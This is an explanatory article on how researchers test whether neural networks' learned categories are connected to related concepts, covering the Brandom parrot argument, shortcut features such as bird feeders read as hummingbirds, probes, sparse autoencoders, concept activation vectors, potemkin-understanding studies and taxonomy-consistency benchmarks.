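# Testing whether a neural network's learned categories are linked to related concepts

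## Why a correct label may not show a grasp of the concept

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "hummingbird" or "blue jay". Its developers train it on pictures that people have already labelled, and they usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. A person who can label hummingbirds ordinarily also knows that a hummingbird is an animal, that it has wings, and that it is not a bee. High accuracy does not show whether anything in the network corresponds to that knowledge. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, have developed ways to test for this by looking for links between a category the network has learned and concepts related to it in meaning.

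In *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to utter "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a competent human observer would report something red. The philosophical version of the problem is to explain what the observer has that the parrot lacks.

A parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red and a person who reports the colour share what Brandom calls a "reliable differential responsive disposition", a tendency to respond in one way to one kind of stimulus and differently to others. Iron has such a disposition, because it rusts in some environments and not in others, and so does a thermostat. Brandom, expounding the views of the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, holds that knowledge of the world requires these dispositions but that they are far from enough. The person also treats "red" as a reason for "coloured",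 as following from "scarlet" and as ruling out "green". She need not infer that the thing is red, but her report can support other claims and be supported by others. The noise has no such role for the parrot, though a bystander may still learn something from it, as from a gauge, because the bystander draws the inferences. Similarly, a birdwatcher who reads a network's label "hummingbird" on a screen and concludes that a small feathered animal is nearby could be drawing an inference that the network does not.

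Real parrots may meet the standard that Brandom's parrot fails. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, applies that standard unchanged to Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied for thirty years. Nelson concedes that Alex's correct colour words would probably not convince a follower of Brandom. He relies instead on Alex's answers to "how many?", because nobody can answer that question without settling what kind of thing to count, which connects the number word to another concept. Some philosophers reject the idea that inference makes a concept what it is, but Nelson's argument shows how to turn the standard into a test by finding a task that cannot be solved with the label alone.

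### From the parrot to the classifier

Tim Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies this to neural networks by distinguishing a concept's extension from its meaning. The extension is the collection of things that fall under the concept. For Räz, a network grasps the meaning when it represents some of the concept's inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal, has a head and usually has fur. This requires only abilities, not mental states or consciousness. People draw on the meaning of "cat" when they label pictures of cats, but they give the network only the labelled pictures, which are part of the extension, and no set of examples determines by itself which concept it exemplifies.

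People in a similar position are easy to find. Nelson cites Allen and Hauser's example of someone who learns to sort distributors from other car engine parts by their shape. That person sorts correctly but may have no idea what a distributor is for.

Räz argues that predicting well on new pictures is not enough to show that a network has found the right concepts. Networks that predict well still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error, and philosophers of science have long known that a model can predict successfully while misdescribing its target. Räz still thinks that networks can learn more than extensions. A network that sorts cats from dogs may come to represent fur, heads and paws, which both animals share and which nobody labelled. In one experiment he reviews, a network trained to classify scenes had developed a detector for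 aeroplanes, apparently because they helped it to recognise airfields and hangars. Training on labels can therefore produce some of the relations that make up meaning, but a correct label alone does not show whether it has done so.

### The hummingbird and the feeder

Image classifiers can mistake a bird feeder for a hummingbird. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for cues that accompany a class without belonging to it. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training pictures for "hummingbird", and part of one is visible in another 15%. The researchers then collected photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four different ImageNet classifiers labelled these "hummingbird". The classifiers gave the same label to photographs of bees on a feeder, although ImageNet has a separate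 "bee" class.

Such a cue predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the concept, and researchers call it a shortcut. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) gives the usual explanation: networks learn shortcuts because training rewards whatever reduces error, and colour, texture and background are often easier to learn than the features of the object itself.

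Neuhaus and colleagues point out that nobody could have found the feeder problem by monitoring test accuracy. The test pictures labelled "hummingbird" do contain hummingbirds, so a network that also responds to feeders can score just as well on them. The missing link shows only in pictures of a feeder without a bird. "Hummingbird" implies "animal", so a person who saw only an empty feeder would not use the word. Whatever the four classifiers represented about animals did not prevent them from applying the label. This does not show that they represented nothing about birds. Neuhaus and colleagues describe a classifier that learns the proper features of a hummingbird and adds the feeder to them.

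The feeder is one of 322 such cues that the search found across 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For 100 of these cues, the researchers gathered 75 pictures each that show the cue without the object, and scored classifiers on how well they separated these from genuine test pictures of the class. A score of 1 means that the classifier gives every genuine picture a higher probability for the class than any picture showing only the cue. Classifiers with higher accuracy did not always score higher. VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet alone, had 87.1% test accuracy and scored 0.882, while a vision transformer with 86.0% accuracy scored 0.917. The transformer had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet in which "bird feeder" is a class of its own. This may have weakened its association between feeders and the label "hummingbird", though the researchers found that such training reduces the problem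 without removing it. The scores do not measure how often these errors would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only pictures that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong.

Those classifiers are now several years old, and more recent work has tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) used artificially constructed pictures to isolate the effect of objects often appearing together in training. All the models it evaluated were susceptible, to varying extents, to reporting an object because the picture contained other objects that usually appear with it. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used pictures of objects missing an essential part, and found that current models often report the part as visible. In these cases, the model associates the object with its part so strongly that the association overrides what the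 picture shows.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), by contrast, compared a decade of models on describing images and found very few invented objects in the newer multimodal models' descriptions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that ordinary pictures seldom conflict with familiar associations, while the other two benchmarks are designed to include such conflicts.

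A category that rests on the wrong cue works only while the cue and the category occur together, so it may fail on new inputs. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a model that developers had trained further on questions about videos. On questions from the same source, the model gained more from the video than before, but it also relied on a shortcut that linked the wording of questions to their answers. On a different set of questions, its overall accuracy was no better than before the extra training, while its accuracy from the text alone had risen by 17.0 points. The shortcut had replaced part of what the model previously drew from the video, and this could not be seen from the overall accuracy.

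### Activations, directions, probes and interventions

Researchers have to look at the computation between picture and label to find out what a network's label depends on. In a network that labels birds, for example, a photograph enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the output of the layer before. The list that a layer computes for a given photograph is its activation, which can be treated as a vector **a**, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In the last step of a typical classifier, each label *k* has a weight vector **w**ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ. The network computes the score **w**ₖ·**a** + *b*ₖ for each label and outputs the label with the highest score.

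A direction is a vector **v** in the same space. The dot product **a**·**v** measures how far a photograph's activation **a** extends along **v**. If **a**·**v** is reliably larger for photographs of blue-feathered birds than for other photographs, **v** may be the direction along which the network represents blue feathers.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To look for "has visible wings", a researcher records the bird network's activations for photographs with and without visible wings, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about wings. But the network may not use that information, in which case it would label the birds the same way without it.

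Interventions address this gap. The researcher changes the activation on purpose, lets the remaining layers run and compares the output with what it was before. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with birds. They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and a classifier that reads species from its activations. With the help of a second network, a sparse autoencoder, they rewrote each activation **x** as a combination of 24,576 possible features, most of them at zero, each with its own direction. One feature responded to blue feathers. The rewriting is imperfect, so they recorded the error, lowered the value of the chosen feature, rebuilt the activation and added the error back. The result is

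**x**′ = **x** + (*f*′ − *f*) **d**,

where *f* and *f*′ are the old and new values of the feature and **d** is its direction. The error cancels out, and the altered activation differs from the original along that one direction only.

When Stevens and colleagues suppressed the "blue feathers" feature for a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This shows that the label "blue jay" depended on that feature for this photograph, whereas a probe could have shown only that blue feathers were readable from the activations. The result is modest evidence about the network in general, because the researchers found their features by manual exploration and present worked examples without a success rate. It also concerns only one link, from a visible property to a label. The label could change in the same way in a network that doesn't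 connect either species to "animal".

### Three senses of "neighbour"

A concept can be "near" a category in at least three senses, and researchers can easily measure one and draw a conclusion about another.

Concepts can be related because they occur together in the data. The usual measure is a conditional probability, the chance that B is present given that A is. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) applies it to objects in rooms, where a model trained on scenes that often contain both chairs and tables may learn to report a table whenever there is a chair. The probability can depend heavily on which concept is given. In ImageNet's training pictures, only about 15% of hummingbird pictures show a fully visible feeder, but 100% of pictures with a hummingbird feeder are in the class "hummingbird", because Neuhaus and colleagues found such feeders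 in no other class. The training pictures therefore contain no counterexample to the shortcut of labelling any picture with such a feeder "hummingbird".

Concepts can also be neighbours inside the network, when the vectors that represent them lie close together. Closeness is commonly measured by cosine similarity, **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖‖**v**‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Blue jays and Clark's nutcrackers would probably score fairly high, since they look alike. This measure is symmetric, so A is always as close to B as B is to A. "Every hummingbird is a bird" holds in one direction only, so a similarity score cannot express it by itself.

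Finally, concepts can be neighbours because inference connects them, which is the sense that Brandom's parrot illustrates. *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (Brandom, 2015) distinguishes several such relations, which apply readily to birds. Anyone who claims that a thing is a hummingbird is committed to its being a bird, whether or not they realise it. Someone entitled to claim that it is a bird has some entitlement to expect that it flies, though learning that it is a penguin would cancel this. The claim that it is a hummingbird is also incompatible with the claim that it is a bee. These relations can connect concepts even when the things they apply to do not look alike or appear together. Hummingbirds and ostriches do not much resemble each other and rarely share a photograph, yet both are birds, and what holds of birds in general holds of both.

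A network can also learn an inference that doesn't belong to the concept. In the feeder case, the classifiers in effect inferred "hummingbird" from the presence of a feeder alone, and in their training data that inference was always correct. An inference's reliability within a dataset therefore doesn't show whether it belongs to the concept.

The three senses agree for many pairs. Wings appear in most photographs of hummingbirds, a network may well represent the two close together, and hummingbirds do have wings. A test that finds "wings" near "hummingbird" could be detecting any of these facts. The informative pairs are those on which the senses disagree, such as a hummingbird and its feeder, or a hummingbird and an ostrich.

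## Choosing the links to test and checking them first in the outputs

A researcher who wants to know whether a network links "penguin" to related concepts has to decide beforehand which links to look for. Otherwise it is easy to run many comparisons and conclude afterwards that the links that came out well were the ones that mattered. It also helps to write down how consistently each link holds. "A penguin is a bird" has no exceptions, while "a bird flies" has many, including penguins.

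| Type of link | Example for "penguin" | How firmly it holds | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | A penguin is a bird, a vertebrate and an animal. | No exceptions | The network accepts "penguin" and rejects "bird" for the same picture. |
| Part | A penguin has a beak, feathers and flippers. | Nearly always, but a picture may hide them | The network denies that penguins have feathers. |
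| Property | A penguin swims and cannot fly. | True of every species, though young chicks cannot swim yet | The network credits penguins with flight because most birds fly. |
| Contrast | No penguin is a puffin, a fish or a mammal. | No exceptions | The network accepts both "penguin" and "puffin" for one animal. |
| Consequence | A penguin hatched from an egg. | No exceptions | The network accepts that the animal is a penguin and denies that it hatched. |

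Most of these links hold in one direction only, so the list should include the converse ("every bird is a penguin") as a claim the network ought to reject. The list needs about as many false claims as true ones, because otherwise a network that answers "yes" to everything would do well. The researcher also has to set a threshold before seeing the results. For example, a network might count as lacking the link to "bird" if it rejects "bird" for more than 5% of the pictures it labels "penguin". The exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

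Most of these tests do not work on an ordinary image classifier, because it returns only labels and may not have one for "bird". A researcher can add up its probabilities for all the bird species, but that total can never be lower than the probability of "penguin", so the network would pass regardless of what it had learned. Most tests that use only outputs therefore involve language models and vision-language models, which a researcher can ask about each link directly.

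### Where the right answers come from

For image networks, researchers often take the correct links from WordNet, an English database that groups nouns under the broader kinds they belong to. WordNet, which is also the source of ImageNet's classes, mixes everyday kinds with technical ones. In an example from Tan, Qing and Gong's *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025), the path from "animal" to "anemone fish" passes through "spiny-finned fish". WordNet also places penguins under "sphenisciform seabird". Many people who know what a penguin is have never met that term, so a network that fails to make this link may only lack the vocabulary. The hierarchy is also uneven. Tan and colleagues used only two relatively well-structured parts of ImageNet's hierarchy, and they refined those before testing.

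Human judgements avoid the technical vocabulary. Researchers ask people to rate how similar two concepts are or to list a concept's properties. But similarity ratings do not distinguish between kinds of link. For example, people may rate penguins as similar to puffins because both have black and white plumage. People also disagree with each other. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) compared a language model with people on 25 normatively sensitive concepts, and on 22 of them the model was on average more similar to any given person than people were to each other. Agreement with people is therefore a weak standard for such concepts, though people probably agree more about penguins.

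The conclusion can also depend on how the models are questioned. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts, this time with 21 language models. The models' lists correlated very poorly with people's lists but well with each other's, and larger models did no better. When asked to rate concepts instead, the models showed a reasonable grasp of the categories.

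Expert rules are more precise, and for species they are probably the best source, but they can conflict with the ordinary concept. Many biologists count birds as reptiles because birds descend from dinosaurs, so a network that accepts "reptile" for a penguin is wrong by everyday usage but right by theirs. The specification therefore has to state which usage it follows.

An invented taxonomy lets the researcher choose every link. One can state that every dax is a blicket and that no blicket is a wug, then ask whether a dax can be a wug. Nobody can dispute the answer, and the network cannot have seen it in training. Supplying the hierarchy also makes mistakes easier to classify. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) sorts faulty reasoning about a supplied set of kinds into four types, including reading the hierarchy in the wrong direction. But success shows only that the model can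 use links it has just read, and gives little evidence about which links it learned for real categories such as penguins.

None of these sources is adequate alone, so the safest items are those on which several agree, such as "a penguin is a bird". The researcher can report disputed items separately.

### Cases that separate meaning from resemblance

The pairs on which the three senses of "neighbour" disagree also provide the best test cases. For the category "bird", a penguin is an atypical member because it swims and does not fly, and a bat is a similar non-member because it has wings and flies. A network that relies on wings and flight would tend to accept the bat and reject the penguin, while a network that has the concept should do the reverse. Sparrows and trucks cannot distinguish these networks, because both networks would classify them correctly.

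Testing for co-occurrence requires a different kind of case. Pictures of penguins often contain ice, so a researcher can compare penguins on bare rock with puffins on ice. In text, penguins and polar bears often appear together although they live at opposite ends of the Earth. A model that relies on this association might label as true the statement that polar bears hunt penguins in the wild.

Made-up words remove the history of co-occurrence altogether. A researcher can tell a model that a florp is a kind of penguin and ask whether florps have backbones, whether they fly and whether every penguin is a florp. A good control uses nearly the same words without the link, such as "a florp lives among penguins". A florp might then be a seal or a crab, and a model that still concludes that it has feathers is relying on the company the word keeps. (Made-up properties, as opposed to made-up words,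 belong to the induction experiments covered later.)

Results for these groups should be kept separate. A model that gets 95% of typical cases and 60% of reversed cases right averages about 78% on an equal mix, which hides the difference the researcher built the cases to find.

### Defining a concept and then using it

People often test understanding by asking for a definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is a sound test for a language model. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns each relevant string, such as a definition or an example, 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it is not. Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will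 give a wrong definition and write haikus with the same fault.

A few well-chosen questions can therefore be enough to test whether a person understands a concept. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must interpret the concept as *f*\*. A model shows "potemkin understanding", named after the façades of Potemkin villages, if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation still differs from *f*\*. Keystones are valid tests for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, which Mancoridis and colleagues set out to check.

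The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. When a model defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task: judging whether examples were instances of the concept, producing an instance under constraints (such as a slant rhyme that includes the word "gravity"), and editing an example so that it became or stopped being an instance.

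The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the generation tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and about 28% of the classification examples. The researchers report the classification rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would correspond to guessing. The figures for single models and domains are much less reliable. For instance, Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, but each model produced only one response for each of the nine concepts there. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

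A model might fail because it consistently applies a wrong version of the concept, or because it applies no version consistently. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models generate instances and non-instances of each concept, then prompted each model in a separate query to classify what it had generated. The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance. Scores averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A low score does not mean that the model applies the concept correctly, because a model that made the same mistake in both steps would also score low.

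In another, automated procedure, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded both its own answers and versions to which it had been told to add an error. The average score was 0.62, which is twice the rate of unexpected grades (about 31%). The researchers describe this score as a lower bound, because the procedure doesn't detect mistakes that the model itself fails to notice. The two measures rank models very differently. For example, o3-mini was the most coherent model on the first but scored 0.66 on the second, slightly worse than average. The two are therefore probably not measuring a single ability.

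The most detailed criticism comes from *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It mainly objects to the keystone assumption. Students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply them, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The post also criticises the lack of a human baseline and suggests that the doubling served to inflate the numbers. This last complaint is partly mistaken, because the post halves all three rates when the researchers had doubled only the classification rate. The 40% figures therefore stand.

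The other two objections seem stronger. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the first by enlarging the keystone to include several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. But their criterion was strict. It required ten further correct answers, and a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. They also give examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, instead of a human baseline, but these examples cannot show how often people make other errors.

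Work on related tasks suggests that people are less coherent than assumed in the keystone argument. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared stated differences between emotions with those implied by other judgements, for both people and models. The correlation was up to 0.55 for models and only 0.06 for people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in people's and models' everyday reasoning. Neither paper tested people on the define-then-use tasks, so people's rate of inconsistency on those is unknown, but unlikely to be zero.

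#### Results on models from 2026

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the approach to newer models and different material, the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Besides solving the puzzles, five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) had to write the rule as a program, judge whether other pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. The models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles, but passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

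Some of this drop is expected because the model must pass five tests instead of one. To isolate the effect of variety, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. Five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one task repeated five times. Without the task of inventing a pair, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared under simple repetition, which suggests that the problem is more the model's unreliability than an inability to use rules it can state. GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent in the main results, where it passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

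Beger and colleagues also report that models frequently contradict rules that they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Low agreement is expected here, because a wrong answer must disagree with any program that handles that case correctly. The figure mainly shows that the errors did not come from following a subtly faulty program. A computer executes the program, while the model has to work through the grid itself, usually with little reasoning in these tests, so it can make mistakes even when it has stated the right rule, as people do with long division.

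The results support using similar non-members. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong outputs that people had produced, but none of those that a program had made by recolouring a patch of the grid. The researchers also calculated that a model that rejected every pair would score 16% on the new puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 14%, so their scores are little evidence that they grasped the rules.

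Some evidence comes from ordinary concepts too. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when definitions of technical terms have been falsified. Every model missed the change in 69 definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes the reasoning model had pointed out the problem and then dismissed it. In one case, however, the researchers had only deleted the phrase "in a primary element" from an account of when a standby element takes over. A charitable reader might accept the result, which is more incomplete than false.

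### The right species and the wrong order

The most direct output test for pictures is to ask for a label at every level of a taxonomy. Tan and colleagues built about one million four-choice questions from six taxonomies. Given a photograph of a bird, a model had to choose its order, family, genus and species in separate questions. The three wrong options were the other labels at the same level that another network rated most similar to the picture.

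Their main measure is hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA), the share of pictures for which the model is right at every level:

HCA = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ; *Y*ⱼ) = *y*ᵢⱼ]

Here *N* is the number of pictures, *f*(*x*ᵢ; *Y*ⱼ) is the model's choice for picture *i* among the labels at level *j*, and *y*ᵢⱼ is the correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so a mistake at any level makes the product 0. Subtracting HCA from the accuracy at the most specific level gives the share of pictures for which the model's species label is correct but at least one of its more general labels is wrong.

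| Model | Birds: species right (%) | Birds: every level right (%) | Plants: species right (%) | Plants: every level right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.0 | 66.4 | 55.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.6 | 57.3 | 42.6 | 19.2 |
| BioCLIP2 | 92.9 | 55.8 | 95.3 | 37.9 |

BioCLIP2, a biology-specific network that matches pictures with names, was the best of these at naming species. Yet for 37% of the bird pictures, it named the species correctly but got a more general label wrong. GPT-4o did the same for 5% of the bird pictures and 27% of the plant pictures. Rewording the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning and even including a complete bird taxonomy made little difference to the models on which the researchers tried these changes.

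The gap depends partly on the depth of the taxonomy, which has six levels for plants and four for birds. If a model were right 89% of the time at each of the five levels above species, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake on about 44% of plants. GPT-4o's error rate was roughly the same on the plants whose species it got right. Occasional errors at each level can therefore produce a low HCA, so researchers should also report accuracy at each level. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

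Tan and colleagues then replaced each picture with the correct species name to test whether the models knew the taxonomy. When GPT-4o was given the name, it got every level right for 96.9% of the animals in a large collection of wildlife photographs. When it was given the photographs, it got a higher level wrong for about a third of the animals whose species it had identified. GPT-4o had therefore linked the names to the wider groups, but it often failed to use those links when it started from a picture. Open models did much worse even with the name. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every level right for 52.1% of the same animals, so the researchers attribute the open models' failures to the language model and not the visual part.

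The taxonomy may be causing some of the errors. Given the correct names, GPT-4o traced the full path for 89.6% of the animals taken from ImageNet but for only 42.3% of the manufactured objects. It seems unlikely that the model has learned so much less about furniture and tools than about animals. WordNet's intermediate categories for objects may be harder to agree on. If so, a low HCA on objects is weak evidence of missing links.

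Four-choice questions also force a model to answer at a level of detail that the researcher has picked. In an open-ended answer, a model might call a Norway spruce a "conifer", which is correct but less specific. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) scores such answers by hierarchical precision and recall. In the usual form of these measures, precision is the share of the answer's path through the taxonomy that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct path that the answer covers. "Conifer" therefore has perfect precision but lower recall. This method is fairer to less specific answers, but it scores each answer separately, so it cannot detect a model that answers "Norway spruce" to one question and "no" when asked whether the same tree is a conifer.

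### Consistent answers from separate facts

Training can make models more consistent. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on their plant questions, and its HCA on plants rose from 17.7% to 29.3%. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds training objectives that reward agreement along the path from general to specific, which also reduced inconsistency. Neither result shows how the models arrive at the more consistent answers.

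A network could store "penguins are birds", "penguins are vertebrates" and "penguins are animals" as three separate facts. Another could store only the first, along with the facts that birds are vertebrates and vertebrates are animals, and infer the other two. Both would score perfectly on questions about penguins. Made-up words would not distinguish them either, because a model told that a florp is a kind of penguin can infer that florps are vertebrates from the stored fact that penguins are, without using what it has stored about birds. Real models may do some of each, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whatever understanding they have is spread over "a motley mix of mechanisms".

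Inconsistent answers are ambiguous too. When Tan and colleagues trained a simple probe for each level of the taxonomy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations, the probes' labels for birds and plants were much more consistent than the model's answers. The activations therefore contained the information in some form, but the probes had learned the taxonomy from labelled examples, and the model may have been unable to use that information.

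*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) holds that crediting someone with understanding means expecting their competence to transfer to new and counterfactual tasks. But a model's answer to a counterfactual question may not show how it stores facts. If asked to suppose that birds had no backbones, a capable model can reason in words about what follows for penguins, whichever way it stores the facts. Removing the stored link between "bird" and "vertebrate" would distinguish the two networks. The one with three separate facts would still call a penguin a vertebrate, while the other could no longer derive that answer through the link.

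## Finding the category inside the network

Before researchers can measure or remove a link between "bird" and "vertebrate", they have to find what in the network corresponds to each concept. Ordinary training doesn't assign concepts to particular places, so they must either infer the places from the network's activity or design the network so that they know them in advance. A mistake here affects every later test. If the part of the network labeled "bird" actually responds to feathers, a missing link to "vertebrate" isn't evidence about the network's concept of a bird.

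### Matching single units to image regions

Network dissection, which dates from 2017, looks for concepts in single units. In many image networks a unit is a filter, which checks every part of a picture for one pattern and produces a coarse grid of activations. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the procedure. The researcher needs pictures in which someone has outlined the concept, such as the head of each bird. For each picture *x*, the researcher keeps only the cells of the grid above a threshold, scales the result up to the size of the picture to get a mask *M*(*x*), and compares this with the outlined region *L*(*x*). The score is the intersection over union:

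IoU = Σₓ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σₓ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

If a head covers 1,000 pixels and the mask covers 800, with 600 in common, the union is 1,200 pixels and the IoU for that picture is 0.5. The researcher repeats this for every concept on the list and labels the unit with the best match if its score is high enough.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that such matches do not show that single units represent human concepts. For a unit to represent a concept, he says, it has to be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the unit has to remove or alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. On his reading of the original results, the evidence for the first condition is weak. Even the best example units reached an IoU of only 30%, and the threshold for counting a unit as a detector was 4%. In ResNet,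 the network with the most interpretable units, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched 37. The evidence for the second condition is little stronger. Removing a unit reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

The low overlaps may understate how well the filters detect concepts, because the mask keeps only the strongest activations. A filter that responded to beaks and eyes could detect heads reliably while covering little of each head. Freiesleben also infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because if the units carry similar information, the other 36 can make up for the loss of any one, but removing them all could be much worse. This objection doesn't affect his main claim, since a concept that depends on 37 units is not in any one of them.

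He adds that networks do not seem to need specialised units. Leavitt and Morcos found that penalising units during training for responding selectively to one class sometimes improved a network's performance. Räz, whom Freiesleben lists among the proponents of single-unit concepts, also accepts that networks spread concepts over many units and probably over several layers.

### Fitting a concept activation vector

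If a concept involves many units, it makes more sense to look for a direction in the whole layer. The concept activation vector (CAV), a method from 2018, does this with examples. To find "flippers", a researcher collects pictures with flippers and pictures without, runs both sets through the network and records the activation **a**ᵢ of one layer for each picture. The label *y*ᵢ is 1 if the picture shows flippers and 0 otherwise. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, commonly by choosing the weights **w** and constant *b* that minimise

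−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log σ(**w**·**a**ᵢ + *b*) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − σ(**w**·**a**ᵢ + *b*))],

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability. The classifier's boundary consists of the points where **w**·**a** + *b* = 0. For any two points **a** and **a**′ on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives **w**·(**a** − **a**′) = 0, so **w** is perpendicular to the boundary. The CAV is this vector scaled to length 1:

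**v** = **w** / ‖**w**‖

Moving an activation a distance ε along **v** raises the classifier's score by ε‖**w**‖, which is more than the same distance would achieve in any other direction. (TCAV scores, which a later section explains, use this movement to test whether a label depends on the concept.)

The result depends heavily on the counterexamples. If the pictures without flippers are random photographs of streets and furniture, a direction for "animal" or "sea" would separate the two sets nearly as well as one for "flippers". Lee and colleagues describe a variant that reduces this dependence by averaging the activations of only the positive examples. However, that average also contains whatever the examples share with every other picture.

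### Training a sparse autoencoder

With a CAV, the researcher has to choose the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find candidate concepts without a list. Researchers use SAEs partly because some units respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One explanation is that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent several. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts.

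The researcher records a layer's activations **x** for a large number of inputs and trains a second network to rebuild them. In its basic form the second network computes

**f** = ReLU(**W**ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ) and **x̂** = **D****f** + **c**,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector **f** usually has many more entries than **x**, and each entry is the value of one feature. The columns of **D** are the features' directions. Training minimises

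‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. The columns of **D** need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns to compensate. Other SAEs drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest feature values for each input.

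Learned features are numbered but not named, so researchers usually look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and decide what those inputs have in common. Stevens and colleagues identified their "blue feathers" feature this way. The size of the dictionary also affects how specific the features are. A small SAE might have one feature for "bird" where a larger one has a dozen for different kinds of bird.

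In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers look for directions more often than for single units. SAEs and linear probes are both common, and the probes are fitted in much the same way as a CAV. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also describes crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on two versions of a model at once to find which features the two share.

### Building the concepts in

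A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, avoids the search by giving each concept its own unit. The first part of the network turns a picture into activations, a middle layer turns these into one value for each named concept (such as wing colour), and the last part predicts the label from those values alone. The training data therefore need concept labels as well as class labels. If the last part is linear, the score for label *k* is Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ*c*ⱼ + *b*ₖ, where *c*ⱼ is the value of concept *j* and the weight *w*ₖⱼ is the link between that concept and the label, such as how much "flippers" counts towards "penguin". A concept that the designers left out, such as "animal", has no unit of its own and so no weight to inspect.

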